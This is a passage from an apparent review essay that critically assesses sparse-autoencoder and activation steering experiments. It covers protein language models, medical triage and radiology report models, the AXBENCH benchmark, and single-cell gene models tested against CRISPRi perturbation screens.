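Hydrophobicity and charge depend mostly on which amino acids a protein contains. To steer structure, which also depends on their arrangement, Hinjos and Urcelay clamped SAE features from *InterPLM*. They chose four targets and, for each, the feature that best matched its Swiss-Prot labels. Their procedure largely followed an earlier experiment on the same small model, *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (Villegas Garcia and Ansuini, 2025), which had not checked whether the resulting sequences would fold.

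Each attempt began with a random sequence of 25 to 40 amino acids. In each of 100 separate rounds, Hinjos and Urcelay hid every position, clamped the feature at all of them, added the reconstruction error back and used ESM-2 to generate a whole new sequence. They kept the sequence in which the feature was most active. A clamp of 1 is about the highest strength these features reach in natural proteins.

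| Target and measure | No clamp | No clamp, corrected | Clamp of 5 | Clamp of 5, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix: share of amino acids | 54% | 77% | 72% | 75% |
| Beta strand: share of amino acids | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11% | 6% |
| Coiled coil: share of sequences flagged | 0% | 0% | 6% | 33% |
| Zinc finger: share with a complete motif | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only helix improved consistently, and it is hard to tell how much the clamp contributed. With the correction, sequences were 77% helix without a clamp and between 75% and 80% with one. Without the correction, the share rose from 54% to between 72% and 76% with clamping. But Hinjos and Urcelay took the unclamped sequences from the last of the 100 rounds and the clamped ones from the round in which the helix feature was most active. Choosing the unclamped sequences in the same way might also have raised their helix share.

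The coiled-coil result is a false positive. A coiled coil consists of two or more helices wound around each other, but the detection program flagged long single helices. Clamping did produce some beta strands, although the correction usually reduced them.

The zinc finger is the most instructive failure. In the type Hinjos and Urcelay targeted, two cysteines and two histidines hold a zinc ion and must sit at particular distances from one another. The zinc-finger feature was the best detector of the four features, with an F1 score of 0.907. They clamped it at up to eight times its natural maximum, yet none of the 1,600 clamped sequences contained a complete motif. With the correction, the sequences did score slightly higher in a program that rates similarity to zinc fingers, mainly because they contained more histidine.

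An SAE feature may detect a concept well without producing it when clamped. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the encoder as the part of an SAE that detects and the decoder as the part that generates. An F1 score tests only the encoder. If the SAE's reconstruction error is kept, clamping a feature shifts the model's activations along that feature's decoder direction, which the score doesn't test.

The editing procedure also cannot specify where an amino acid should go. By layer 4, attention has combined information from many positions, so a feature can recognise an arrangement spread along the sequence, but clamping it everywhere gives every position the same push. That can make histidine more common throughout the sequence. ESM-2 also filled all the hidden positions at once, so the amino acid chosen at one could not depend on those chosen at the others. Even if cysteine and histidine each made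 up 10% of the sequence, the chance of the right amino acid at four given positions would be only 1 in 10,000. A helix needs less coordination because it depends largely on which amino acids are common within a short stretch.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, point out that researchers often assume interpretable features will be good for steering language models. The zinc-finger feature is a clear counterexample, at least with this procedure. ESM-2 may still use the feature, however. A fairer test of whether it does would be to hide one cysteine in a natural zinc finger and see whether ablating the feature makes the model less likely to predict that cysteine.

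Beta strands are easier to steer in a model that generates structures directly. In *FoldSAE*, Szymczak, Zarzecki and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE inside RFdiffusion, a diffusion model rather than a language model. It creates a protein's three-dimensional backbone by gradually removing noise from the positions of its atoms. They multiplied features associated with the target structure by 1 + λ and features associated with its absence by 1 − λ. Raising λ steadily increased the share of the targeted structure, whether helices or strands, but more designs failed once the size of λ exceeded about 0.4. RFdiffusion adjusts all positions together over many steps, so two strands can line up. The researchers also changed many features at once, so the type of model may not be the only reason for their success.

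### Features as rewards

Features can also guide a model without anyone editing its activations. *Generative Modeling of Intrinsically Disordered Protein Regions by Reinforcing Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Liu, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026) uses features only as detectors and trains the model until its sequences activate them. Disordered regions are stretches of protein with no fixed shape. Some help direct proteins to particular parts of the cell, and others increase or decrease gene activity.

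Liu and colleagues trained a model called IDiom from scratch on 54 million predicted disordered regions, then trained a TopK SAE on its activations. For each of eight functions, they chose the 30 features most over-represented in human sequences with that function. IDiom then generated sequences, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to increase this reward:

reward = share of target features active − length penalty − diversity penalty

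A feature counts as active if it activates anywhere in the sequence. Each penalty is the square of the relative distance from a target value, so a sequence 10% too long loses 0.01. The diversity penalty discourages sequences that repeat a few amino acids. A frozen copy of the original IDiom supplies the activations for scoring, so the model cannot raise its reward by changing how it computes the features.

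After training, the sequences activated 90% of the target features on average. Adding the directions of all 30 features to the original model's activations activated only 24%. Because training rewarded activating these features, the 90% mainly confirms that the training worked. Natural sequences with the same functions activated only 21% of the features, so a working region evidently doesn't need most of them.

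Liu and colleagues used only predictors to assess whether the new sequences would work. ProtGPS rated them above natural sequences for five of the six targeted parts of the cell. This test is partly circular because ProtGPS had learned from the same proteins that supplied the target features. Liu and colleagues therefore used a second predictor to check whether each sequence would go to the nucleus or the surrounding cytoplasm. Sequences produced by training with feature rewards ranked first or second for the expected location in all six cases. For turning genes on, the average predicted strength was 11.2 with feature rewards, compared with 6.8 with steering and 5.3 for natural sequences. Liu and colleagues say laboratory checks are still necessary, and predictions so far above those for natural sequences would be especially worth checking.

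Training can also arrange features along a sequence, which a uniform push cannot do. When Liu and colleagues combined 30 features for attaching to chromosomes with 30 for turning genes on or off, an average of 53 of the 60 became active. The chromosome features favour positively charged amino acids, while those for turning genes on favour negatively charged ones, and the model placed the two sets in separate stretches of the sequence.

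Because training changes the model's weights, these results provide little evidence about how the original IDiom used its features. For design, though, the method needs only a good detector, so using the zinc-finger feature as a reward might work better than clamping it. But its F1 score was measured on natural proteins, and training might produce sequences that activate the feature without forming a zinc finger.

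## Trying to correct medical models by intervention

A medical model has to be right about each patient, whereas a protein designer can discard failed sequences and keep one that works. An edit that corrects some of a medical model's answers is therefore useful only if it leaves the right ones alone. Basu and colleagues tested this in March 2026 on triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, with the same 400 short cases they had used for their probe. The probe separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUC of 0.982, while Qwen 2.5 7B's replies flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). If the information is inside the model, an intervention might get the model to act on it.

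### Four interventions on triage

Basu and colleagues tried three interventions on Qwen and one on Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs. Steerling is a concept bottleneck model, so it routes its computation through a layer of named concepts (33,732 medical ones here) whose strengths a user can overwrite. For each intervention, the researchers counted how many missed hazards the model now caught and how many hazards it stopped catching. The random controls made the same kind of edit with randomly chosen concepts, features or directions.

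| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random control (corrected / lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 / 29 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to a high natural level | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | none |
| Qwen, 20 SAE features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen, direction added at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | none |
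| Qwen, direction added at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none |
| Qwen, direction added at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 / 7 |
| Qwen, direction added at layer 23, strength 5 | net gain of 10 | – | 3 / 9 |
| Qwen, direction added at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | none |

Basu and colleagues conclude that current methods correct a minority of errors at best, and that this failure may reflect a fundamental limit on steering a model while it runs. The results support the first conclusion for these particular edits, but they are weak evidence of a fundamental limit because each intervention had its own problems.

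Steerling was a poor candidate for correction because its replies were hardly better than chance. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the benign cases. An edit that only made Steerling answer again at random, flagging 36% of cases (its usual rate for the physician-written hazards in this test), would appear to correct about 36% of the missed hazards and would lose about 64% of the correct detections. The random control had similar results, at 31% and 62%. Basu and colleagues trained no probe on Steerling, so there is no evidence that it had knowledge of the missed hazards for an edit to use. The concepts they edited had an average strength of 0.053 when Steerling caught a hazard and 0.051 when it missed one.

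The SAE result is harder to explain. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features whose strength differed significantly between hazardous and benign cases, and clamped the top 20 at layer 14 to their average strength in correctly detected hazards. This changed nothing, even when they doubled that strength. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit.

A simpler possibility is that the SAE was too poor to steer with. Basu and colleagues trained it on 62,662 token activations, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. On average, 1,455 features were active at each token, so the SAE was hardly sparse, and changing 20 of them may have had little effect. The choice of features was also questionable. These features distinguished hazardous cases from benign ones, so in the hazardous cases that the model missed, they may already have been near the level to which the researchers clamped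 them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the strongest statistical association, as Basu and colleagues did, is not the best method for steering.

Even so, zero changes is surprising, given that a random direction at layer 23 changed the outcome in 14 of the 144 hazards. The result would be the same if the edit was too small to matter or if a software error kept it from reaching the model. Basu and colleagues do not report how far the edit moved the activations, which would help rule out these explanations.

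### Hazard words and hazard directions

Basu and colleagues also used the logit lens to look for six words and numbers, including "emergency", "ambulance" and "911", at the last token of each prompt. At the final layer, their average rank was 13,380 for detected hazards and 16,370 for missed ones, out of 152,064 tokens. Only one of the 144 cases had any of them in the top 100.

Basu and colleagues infer that Qwen represents hazards in a distributed form rather than as likely words. But the last token of the prompt is where the model picks the first word of its reply, and a reply that recommends an ambulance rarely begins with "ambulance". The hazard words were just as absent when Qwen flagged the hazard, so their absence cannot explain the misses. A Jacobian lens, which lists words that a state makes more likely later in the text, would have suited the question better. Their formula for the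 lens they used also omits the final normalisation, whose learned weights can change the ranking of words.

They chose layer 22 for the next intervention because the ranks for detected and missed hazards differed most there relative to their spread. But both average ranks were around 103,000, worse than the roughly 76,000 expected from a random ordering, so the lens's output at that layer was probably not meaningful.

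The intervention they call activation patching is really steering. They subtracted the average activation for missed hazards from the average for detected ones, scaled the difference to a length of 1 and added a multiple of it at the last token. Patching would have replaced the activation with one from another run. Their fourth method, the "truthfulness separator vector", is the same edit one layer later. The second set of results therefore nearly repeats the first, and the random control at layer 23 can serve roughly for both.

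At strength 1, the random direction changed as many outcomes as the chosen directions. Some of these changes may not come from steering, because the baseline replies were random samples, whereas the steered replies always used the most likely next token. At strength 5, the chosen directions gained 10 and 11 cases overall and the random one lost 6, so the direction mattered. The net gain was still growing at strength 10, the highest tested, so this method may be able to correct more than 19 of 79.

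It could also be an overestimate. Basu and colleagues built the directions from the same 144 hazards they tested them on. They also do not report how steering affected the 256 benign cases, 40 of which Qwen had wrongly flagged without steering. A direction that made Qwen send everyone to a doctor would correct many missed hazards and lose few detections, but it would be useless for triage.

### What the 53-point gap contains

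Part of the gap between the probe and Qwen's replies comes from how Basu and colleagues scored the replies. A reply counted as flagging a hazard only if it contained a listed phrase such as "call your doctor". The prompt had Qwen advise a care coordinator, so its replies often used phrases like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which were not on the list. With a refined list, the detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, and missed hazards fell from 79 to 39. Another 21 of the hazards concerned privacy, where a good reply need not mention a doctor or an emergency.

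About half of the "missed" hazards were apparently not missed, and Basu and colleagues derived the steering directions by contrasting replies that matched the original list with replies that did not. The directions may therefore partly encode a choice between "your doctor" and "the patient's provider", and some of the 19 corrections may be changes of wording. Basu and colleagues argue that the list does not bias the steering results because they used it with and without steering, but this does not address the list's effect on the directions themselves.

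The probe may have scored well partly by recognising which cases a physician had written and which were real messages. Basu and colleagues break down Qwen's replies by source but not the probe's scores, though the probe's overall AUC of 0.982 limits how much this could have inflated the result. It means that the probe wrongly ranked about 680 of the 36,864 possible pairs of a hazard and a benign case. Even if all those errors fell among the 8,976 pairs in which a physician wrote both cases, the AUC within that group would still be about 0.92. Among the real messages, which include only 12 hazards, it could be as low as 0.70.

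The source of the cases therefore cannot explain the whole result, but their wording might. The probe reached 0.964 at layer 0, where the model has done little or no processing. Words such as "overdose" or "allergic" may be enough to identify many hazards. Comparing the probe with a word-count classifier would show how much the later layers add, as it would for the legal factors in trade-secret cases.

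The gap also shrinks when the probe and the replies are both scored by the share of hazards they catch. The best probe classified 96.25% of the 400 cases correctly, making 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it caught 129 of the 144, or 90%, compared with 73% for Qwen's replies under the refined list, so a gap of at least 17 points remains. But each probe learned what the physicians counted as a hazard from 320 labelled cases, while Qwen had only a short instruction. Some of the remaining gap may come from different definitions of a hazard, and a few examples in the prompt could reduce it.

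Other measures of the gap give very different sizes. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared models' written reasoning about cancer cases with their final decisions. In 3.1–9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the decision did not follow it. That count excludes anything a model represents but does not write down. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) concluded from a probe of Qwen2.5-7B's internal representations that the model represents danger without using that information in its answers, but the probe was at most 64.5% accurate. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar mismatch outside medicine, between probe results for whether a model needs a tool and whether the model uses one.

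Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe to flag risky cases for a human instead of changing the model's behaviour. This seems more promising than steering, but such a probe may not work on new kinds of text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes for wrong medical answers worked within a dataset but were not reliable enough across datasets to serve as a safety check on their own. Asking the model whether its answer was correct, and reading the probability of "yes", worked as well as the probe. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) instead changes the model's weights, using SAE concepts during fine-tuning to stop the model from relying on quirks of clinical record-keeping.

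### Steering chest X-ray reports

Qwen had no medical training, so its failures might not occur in a specialised model. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues steered MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes the findings section of chest X-ray reports. Microsoft made its language component by training the chat assistant Vicuna further on X-rays and reports.

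Their SAE had as many features as the triage study's, but they trained it on 34.7 million token activations, over 500 times as many, and allowed an average of 256 active features. It was a Matryoshka SAE, which must also rebuild each activation using only the first part of its dictionary. This discourages it from splitting broad concepts into many narrow ones.

GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, described each feature from examples, and the researchers tested whether a language model could use the description to predict where the feature was active. Only 288 features had an F1 score above 0.75, and 7,500 scored below 0.5, the level of random guessing. The highest-scoring features included one for placing or removing chest tubes (0.96) and one for the word "however" (0.93). Some features that respond to images may have scored poorly because GPT-4o saw the text but not the X-rays.

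Bouzid and colleagues then added the directions of well-described features, one at a time, while MAIRA-2 wrote reports for 7,906 X-ray studies. A language model compared each steered report with the unsteered one. Even for the best feature, only 11.3% of reports changed in the intended way and in no other. About 35% did not change, and unintended changes were more common than intended ones. In one report, adding a feature described as immediate notification by telephone introduced mentions of a collapsed lung and a second collection of fluid around the lungs, but did not introduce any mention of a telephone call.

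The judging was sometimes too generous. One feature was supposed to remove comparisons with earlier X-rays, and for one report the judge gave it full marks for the intended change and found no side effects. But the description of the heart's outline had gone from "unchanged" to "unremarkable". A heart that is unchanged since the last X-ray may still be enlarged, so the edit may have turned an abnormal finding into a normal one.

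Successful steering can also make a report wrong. When Bouzid and colleagues boosted a feature for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), a report that had ruled out an effusion described a small one on the left. This counts as an intended change because the study measured control over what MAIRA-2 writes. It did not check whether the steered reports matched the X-rays better.

### Fewer missed findings, more false ones

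In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) steered three radiology models, RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne, to make their reports more accurate, and compared the results with radiologists' reports. To choose features, they tested about 500 candidates per layer, setting each to zero while the model wrote reports for 100 X-rays and then counting the errors. They marked a feature for suppression if errors fell and for boosting if errors rose. They then steered at four layers at once, zeroing the first group and doubling the second, without adding the SAE's reconstruction error.

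A combined score for report quality rose for all three models:

- RadVLM: from 31.5 to 33.2 (a relative gain of 5.4%)
- LLaVA-Rad: from 33.3 to 35.7 (7.2%)
- CheXOne: from 25.0 to 29.2 (17.0%)

The error counts for RadVLM, on 3,314 test X-rays, are less encouraging:

| Type of significant error | Unsteered | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
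| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 |
| False or missing comparison | 265 | 202 | −63 |
| Total | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 |

The score can rise along with the number of errors because of GREEN, the measure with the most weight in it:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

A report with 3 matched findings and 7 errors has a GREEN score of 0.30. If the model recovers one missing finding, the counts become 4 and 6 and the score rises to 0.40. It could then add three false findings and still score 0.31. The score rises as long as each recovered finding brings fewer new errors than 1 divided by the original score. RadVLM started at 0.277, so its limit was about 3.6 new errors per recovered finding. Steering added about two, which is few enough to raise GREEN, but it is not clear that a radiologist would accept that trade. The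 limit is highest for the weakest models, so they can add the most false findings and still improve their score.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and describe it as more complete reporting with some repeated stock phrases. RadGraph and CheXbert, two measures that do penalise false statements, also improved for RadVLM, which partly supports their description. CheXbert fell slightly for LLaVA-Rad, however. The same edits worked better on a second collection of X-rays, where RadVLM made 850 fewer missing-finding errors and 713 fewer errors in total. All these scores are automatic, so it is unclear whether radiologists would prefer the steered reports.

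The screening results are harder to interpret than the two lists suggest. At layer 24 of RadVLM, false findings increased when any one of 494 of the 500 candidate features was zeroed, so the screen may be picking up a general reaction to being edited. If doubling a feature does the opposite of zeroing it, doubling features from the boost lists should have reduced false findings, but the full set of edits increased them by 21%.

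Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also compared which types of error the features affected in each model. The boosted features had very similar error profiles across models, but the suppressed features did not, and they conclude that each model has its own mechanisms for hallucination (stating things the image does not show). Some of the variation could come from the SAEs, since *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) notes that retraining an SAE on the same data produces different features. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues leave comparisons with simpler steering methods to future work.

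### SAE steering against simpler methods

Those comparisons exist for general models. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of making Google's Gemma-2 models include a given concept in their replies. A language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. SAE steering averaged 0.165, while asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.894. Linear probes detected concepts with an average AUC of 0.940, but steering along their directions scored only 0.098, so a direction that detects a concept well may be nearly useless for producing it.

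Wu and colleagues partly blamed the SAEs' poor score on the features' labels, which a language model had written based on the text that activated them. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) explained the problem more fully by distinguishing features that mainly detect patterns in the input from features that mainly affect the output. One Gemma-2 feature was active on the word "primary", but boosting it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". To find features that affect the output, Arad and colleagues boosted each feature on a neutral prompt and measured how much more likely its associated words became.

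Keeping only features with a strong effect raised the SAE score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report compares their filtered scores with the 0.191 and 0.140 published in *AXBENCH*. Their own unfiltered scores were already much higher than those published scores, for reasons they could not explain. They also found that features in the middle layers tend to be weak at both detecting words and producing them. If the same is true of Qwen, layer 14 of 28 was a poor place for the triage study's SAE.

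The May 2026 reply to *AXBENCH*, *Steering LLMs?*, combined this filter with several other changes:

| Choice | *AXBENCH* | *Steering LLMs?* |
|---|---|---|
| Feature labels | Written by a language model | Tags that users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites |
| Check on the feature's output | None | Minimum effect on its associated words |
| Active features per token | More | About 10 |
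| Steering strength | Chosen for each concept | Chosen for each feature and label |

With these changes, SAE steering came close to the score that *AXBENCH* had reported for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. The new labels seem to account for most of the improvement. Removing the output check lowered scores only modestly, and SAEs with more active features did about as well. According to the reply, *AXBENCH* used a single strength for every feature, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it for each concept, so this may not have been a change. Choosing strengths individually makes sense, because *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that features need different amounts of steering for the same effect, depending partly on how crowded their directions are.

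The reply's subtitle, that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", overstates its results, because SAE steering still scored below prompting, the simplest baseline. The LoRA score comes from the original benchmark, and the reply did not rerun LoRA with the new concepts. Tags such as "baseball" and "China" are probably easier targets, since prompting also scored higher with them. The method did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B.

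Using human labels to choose features also loses one of the main advantages of SAEs, that they need no labelled data. *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated song by one of the *AXBENCH* researchers, makes this point and adds that one large SAE can cost more to train than thousands of small supervised models. In medicine, where experts have often labelled the data already, an SAE would need to outperform a direction computed directly from those labels to be worth using.

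A high score on this benchmark would not show that a method can correct a medical model, either. In one example from the reply, the researchers boosted an "alcohol" feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking, which scored 1.5 out of 2. In triage, an irrelevant warning like that is a false alarm. The benchmark's strongest method is still worth trying there, because it takes little compute and does not edit the model's activations directly. Basu and colleagues added a sentence about signs of urgency to Steerling's prompt, but they did not test this on Qwen, where they had found the gap.

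## Testing explanations against gene-perturbation experiments

Cell biologists can check an explanation of a model by experiment, which doctors can rarely do. They switch off one gene in living cells and measure which other genes respond. If an explanation implies that one gene controls another, the experiment may show that it doesn't. In 2026 Ihor Kendiukhov of the University of Tübingen ran a series of such checks on Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained from scratch on measurements of gene activity in single cells.

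### Cells as lists of genes

These models treat each gene as a token and each cell as a sentence. Genes have no natural order, so Geneformer divides each gene's activity in the cell by that gene's typical activity in the training data, then sorts the genes by the result, highest first. A gene with 6 RNA copies where 2 are typical therefore comes before a gene with 50 copies where 50 are typical. Geneformer learns by filling in hidden genes in this list. *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* points out that this approach gives little weight to absolute amounts. scGPT pairs each gene with a value for its activity and learns to predict hidden values.

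Kendiukhov mainly studied a version of Geneformer with 18 layers, each with 18 attention heads. *Transformers for single-cell RNA sequencing* describes the original version, which had six layers. scGPT has 12 layers and was trained on about 33 million cells.

A model trained to fill in hidden genes is rewarded for using any helpful clue, whether or not it is a cause. Suppose gene A switches on both B and C. Cells with more B then also have more C, so the model can use B to predict C. Removing the model's internal representation of B would worsen its prediction of C. A researcher could rightly conclude that the model relies on B, but not that B controls C. Switching off B in a real cell would leave C unchanged, because A would still be active.

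Ablation and patching can show that a component matters to the model, but showing that the model has captured how genes regulate each other requires experiments on cells. CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), which uses a disabled gene-cutting protein to block a chosen gene, makes such experiments possible on a large scale. In 2022 Replogle and colleagues published a screen that silenced 2,024 genes, one per cell, in more than 640,000 cells of K562, a human leukaemia line. Such a screen still doesn't isolate direct regulation, because a silenced gene can affect others through intermediates.

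### Attention against simpler predictors

The developers of both models presented attention weights as a way to find out which genes regulate which. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this use with the K562 screen. For each of 280 silenced genes, Kendiukhov ranked about 2,000 other genes by Geneformer's attention weights between them and the silenced gene in untreated cells. The AUC measures how well this ranking puts genes whose activity changed after the silencing above the others. The main result uses layer 13 (counting from 0), which Kendiukhov chose in advance because its attention best matched known regulation in brain tissue.

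The simplest alternative method ranks genes by how strongly their activity correlates with the silenced gene's. Three others ignore the silenced gene and rank each gene only by the variance of its activity, its average activity, or its dropout rate (the share of cells in which no RNA from that gene is detected). Kendiukhov repeated the comparison on RPE1, a retinal cell line, using layer 15 for the attention figure.

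| Basis for ranking genes | AUC in K562 | AUC in RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Dropout rate | 0.81 | 0.797 |
| Average activity | 0.84 | 0.851 |
| Variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Last three combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Last three plus attention | 0.895 | 0.942 |

Variance ranks genes in the same order whichever gene the experimenters silenced, yet this fixed ranking outperforms attention, which carries information about each particular pair of genes. The benchmark evidently depends mostly on which genes change easily, or whose changes are easy to detect, and only slightly on which genes regulate which. Adding attention to the three single-gene measures changed the AUC by −0.0004 in K562 and by +0.0001 in RPE1.

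RPE1 is the cell type where attention clearly beat correlation. Attention still added nothing to the single-gene measures there, so Kendiukhov concludes that it was only a better stand-in for them. The result is therefore not strong evidence that Geneformer had learned regulation that correlation misses. The advantage also varied between experiments, and in a smaller set of K562 perturbations attention scored lower than correlation (0.55 against 0.65).

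One control fits this conclusion less well. Kendiukhov matched each affected gene in K562 with unaffected genes of similar average, variance and dropout rate. Attention still scored 0.609 on the matched genes, yet it again added nothing to the single-gene measures. If the matching had made those measures useless, adding attention should have improved the predictions, so the matching was probably incomplete or the combined classifier missed something.

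Attention also did fairly well when tested against TRRUST, a database of known links between transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off) and their target genes. At layer 15, attention in K562 cells separated 175 of these links from other pairs with an AUC of 0.750, compared with 0.649 for correlation, and 97% of the association remained after Kendiukhov controlled for correlation between the genes. This result is hard to reconcile with the preprint's title, which says that attention captures co-expression "rather than unique regulatory signal". However, adjusting layer 13's scores for the expression levels of the individual genes cut its AUC on known links from 0.66 to 0.54.

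The journal version, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, appeared in July 2026 with a narrower title and treats the two tests separately. A transcription factor may control a gene that hardly changes when the factor disappears, because other regulators compensate. The journal version also adds a positive control, in which the same analysis found regulatory links that Kendiukhov had planted in artificial data. This makes a fault in the method less likely, though the method could still miss a real signal fainter than the planted one.

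### Removing the regulatory heads

To test whether the heads that match known regulation matter, Kendiukhov ranked all 324 of Geneformer's heads by how well they recovered TRRUST links, then zeroed the outputs of the top ones and measured how far the attention-based AUC fell from 0.704. Random heads served as controls.

| Heads removed | Fall in AUC, best matches to TRRUST | Fall in AUC, random heads |
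|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

Removing even the 50 best-matching heads had no statistically significant effect, whereas removing 20 random heads did. Kendiukhov infers that these "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. But removing 50 random heads had no significant effect either, and it did slightly less damage than removing the 50 regulatory heads. The harm from removing 20 random heads may therefore depend on which 20 were drawn.

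The position of the heads may matter even more. Removing every head in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, left the AUC exactly unchanged, although other edits nearly always shifted it a little. The score most likely came from the attention weights at layer 13, whose AUC was also 0.704 before any removal. The model computes those weights before any of the removed parts act, so removing those parts could not have changed the score, however important they were.

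This would also explain the difference between the top-ranked and randomly chosen heads. Attention matches TRRUST best in layers 15 and 16, so many of the top-ranked heads are probably too late in the network to affect layer 13. About 14 of every 20 randomly chosen heads would come from layers 0 to 12, which are early enough to affect it.

To check that interventions altered the model, Kendiukhov compared its internal states and output logits with and without them in 2,000 cells. The checks covered removing MLPs and making heads' attention uniform, so that every gene received equal weight, but not the head removals in the table. All six interventions checked changed the internal states. Making attention uniform in the ten best-matching heads changed the logits 23 times as much as doing so in ten random heads.

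Kendiukhov takes this as evidence of redundancy, since the model changed but the score did not. Redundancy could explain the result, but so could edits that came too late to affect the score. The logits suggest that the regulatory heads matter more to Geneformer's output than random ones do. A better test of the heads' importance would be to measure how well the model fills in hidden genes after each removal.

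In a more direct test in the same study, Kendiukhov compared the effects of activation patching in scGPT with four sets of results from CRISPR experiments on cells. After correction for multiple tests, the two agreed in only one set, with a rank correlation of 0.20.

### Pathway features and knockdown responses

The residual stream could hold regulatory information that attention weights miss. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained TopK SAEs on every layer of both models. This gave 82,525 active features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. For each feature, Kendiukhov checked five databases for pathways, interactions or regulators shared among the 20 genes that activated it most strongly. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's had at least one match. One Geneformer feature, for example, responds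 to genes involved in cell division.

Kendiukhov then removed 50 well-annotated features from layer 11 of Geneformer, one at a time. For the median feature, removal changed the output 2.36 times as much at genes that fitted its annotation as at other genes. Part of this difference is built into the test, because a feature gets its annotation from the genes where it is most active, and removing it directly changes only the positions where it is active. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, but this is weak evidence about the model because Kendiukhov had to set every gene's activity to the same value for that experiment.

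The knockdown test used 100 silenced genes, 48 of them transcription factors with known targets. Kendiukhov ran 20 cells per silenced gene through Geneformer and looked for features that differed from those in untreated cells. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes, but the changed features matched the known targets for only three of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%).

An SAE trained on a wider range of tissues raised the count to five of 48 factors. None of the original three was among them, which suggests that chance played a large part. A false-positive rate of 5% would alone produce two or three matches.

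Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer, not the SAEs. That may be right, but the test is hard to pass. On average only 2.5 features changed per silenced gene, TRRUST lists only a fraction of real targets, and 20 cells may be too few to show small changes. The cells given to Geneformer had also already responded to the knockdown, so if their measured gene activity showed no clear change in the known targets, the features would be unlikely to show one. Running the same test on the raw measurements would show how many of the 48 factors any method could have detected.

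### Tracing one feature's effects on others

Removing a feature and looking only at the output leaves out the steps in between. In *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, published in June 2026, Kendiukhov measured those steps. The method sets one feature to zero, keeps the SAE's reconstruction error, and runs the remaining layers. SAEs at later layers then show how much each later feature has changed. Over 200 cells, the effect size is:

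d = average change / standard deviation of the change

Kendiukhov counted a link between two features if d was above 0.5 or below −0.5 and the change had the same direction in more than 70% of cells. In Geneformer, removing 120 features one at a time gave 52,116 links. In about 80% of them, removing the first feature weakened the second. Kendiukhov confusingly calls these links inhibitory, even though the first feature normally strengthens the second.

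Many links make biological sense. For example, removing a feature for the response to DNA damage strongly weakened a later feature for unwinding DNA during replication. Among links between annotated features, 52.4% joined two that shared a database term, compared with 8.5% after shuffling the terms. But Kendiukhov had chosen the starting features for their rich annotations. With randomly chosen ones, the share fell to 21–27%, still well above chance.

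The links are also fairly stable as measurements of the model. When Kendiukhov used 50 cells instead of 200, the effect sizes of links found both times had a correlation of 0.97 and always the same sign. The set of links that passed the threshold was less stable, with only 44% of all links found appearing both times.

To compare the links between features with the CRISPRi screens, Kendiukhov turned them into predictions about genes. Kendiukhov listed the 15 genes that most activated each feature and, for each link, paired every gene on the first feature's list with every gene on the second's. If removing the first feature weakened the second, then silencing the first gene in each pair should reduce the activity of the second gene.

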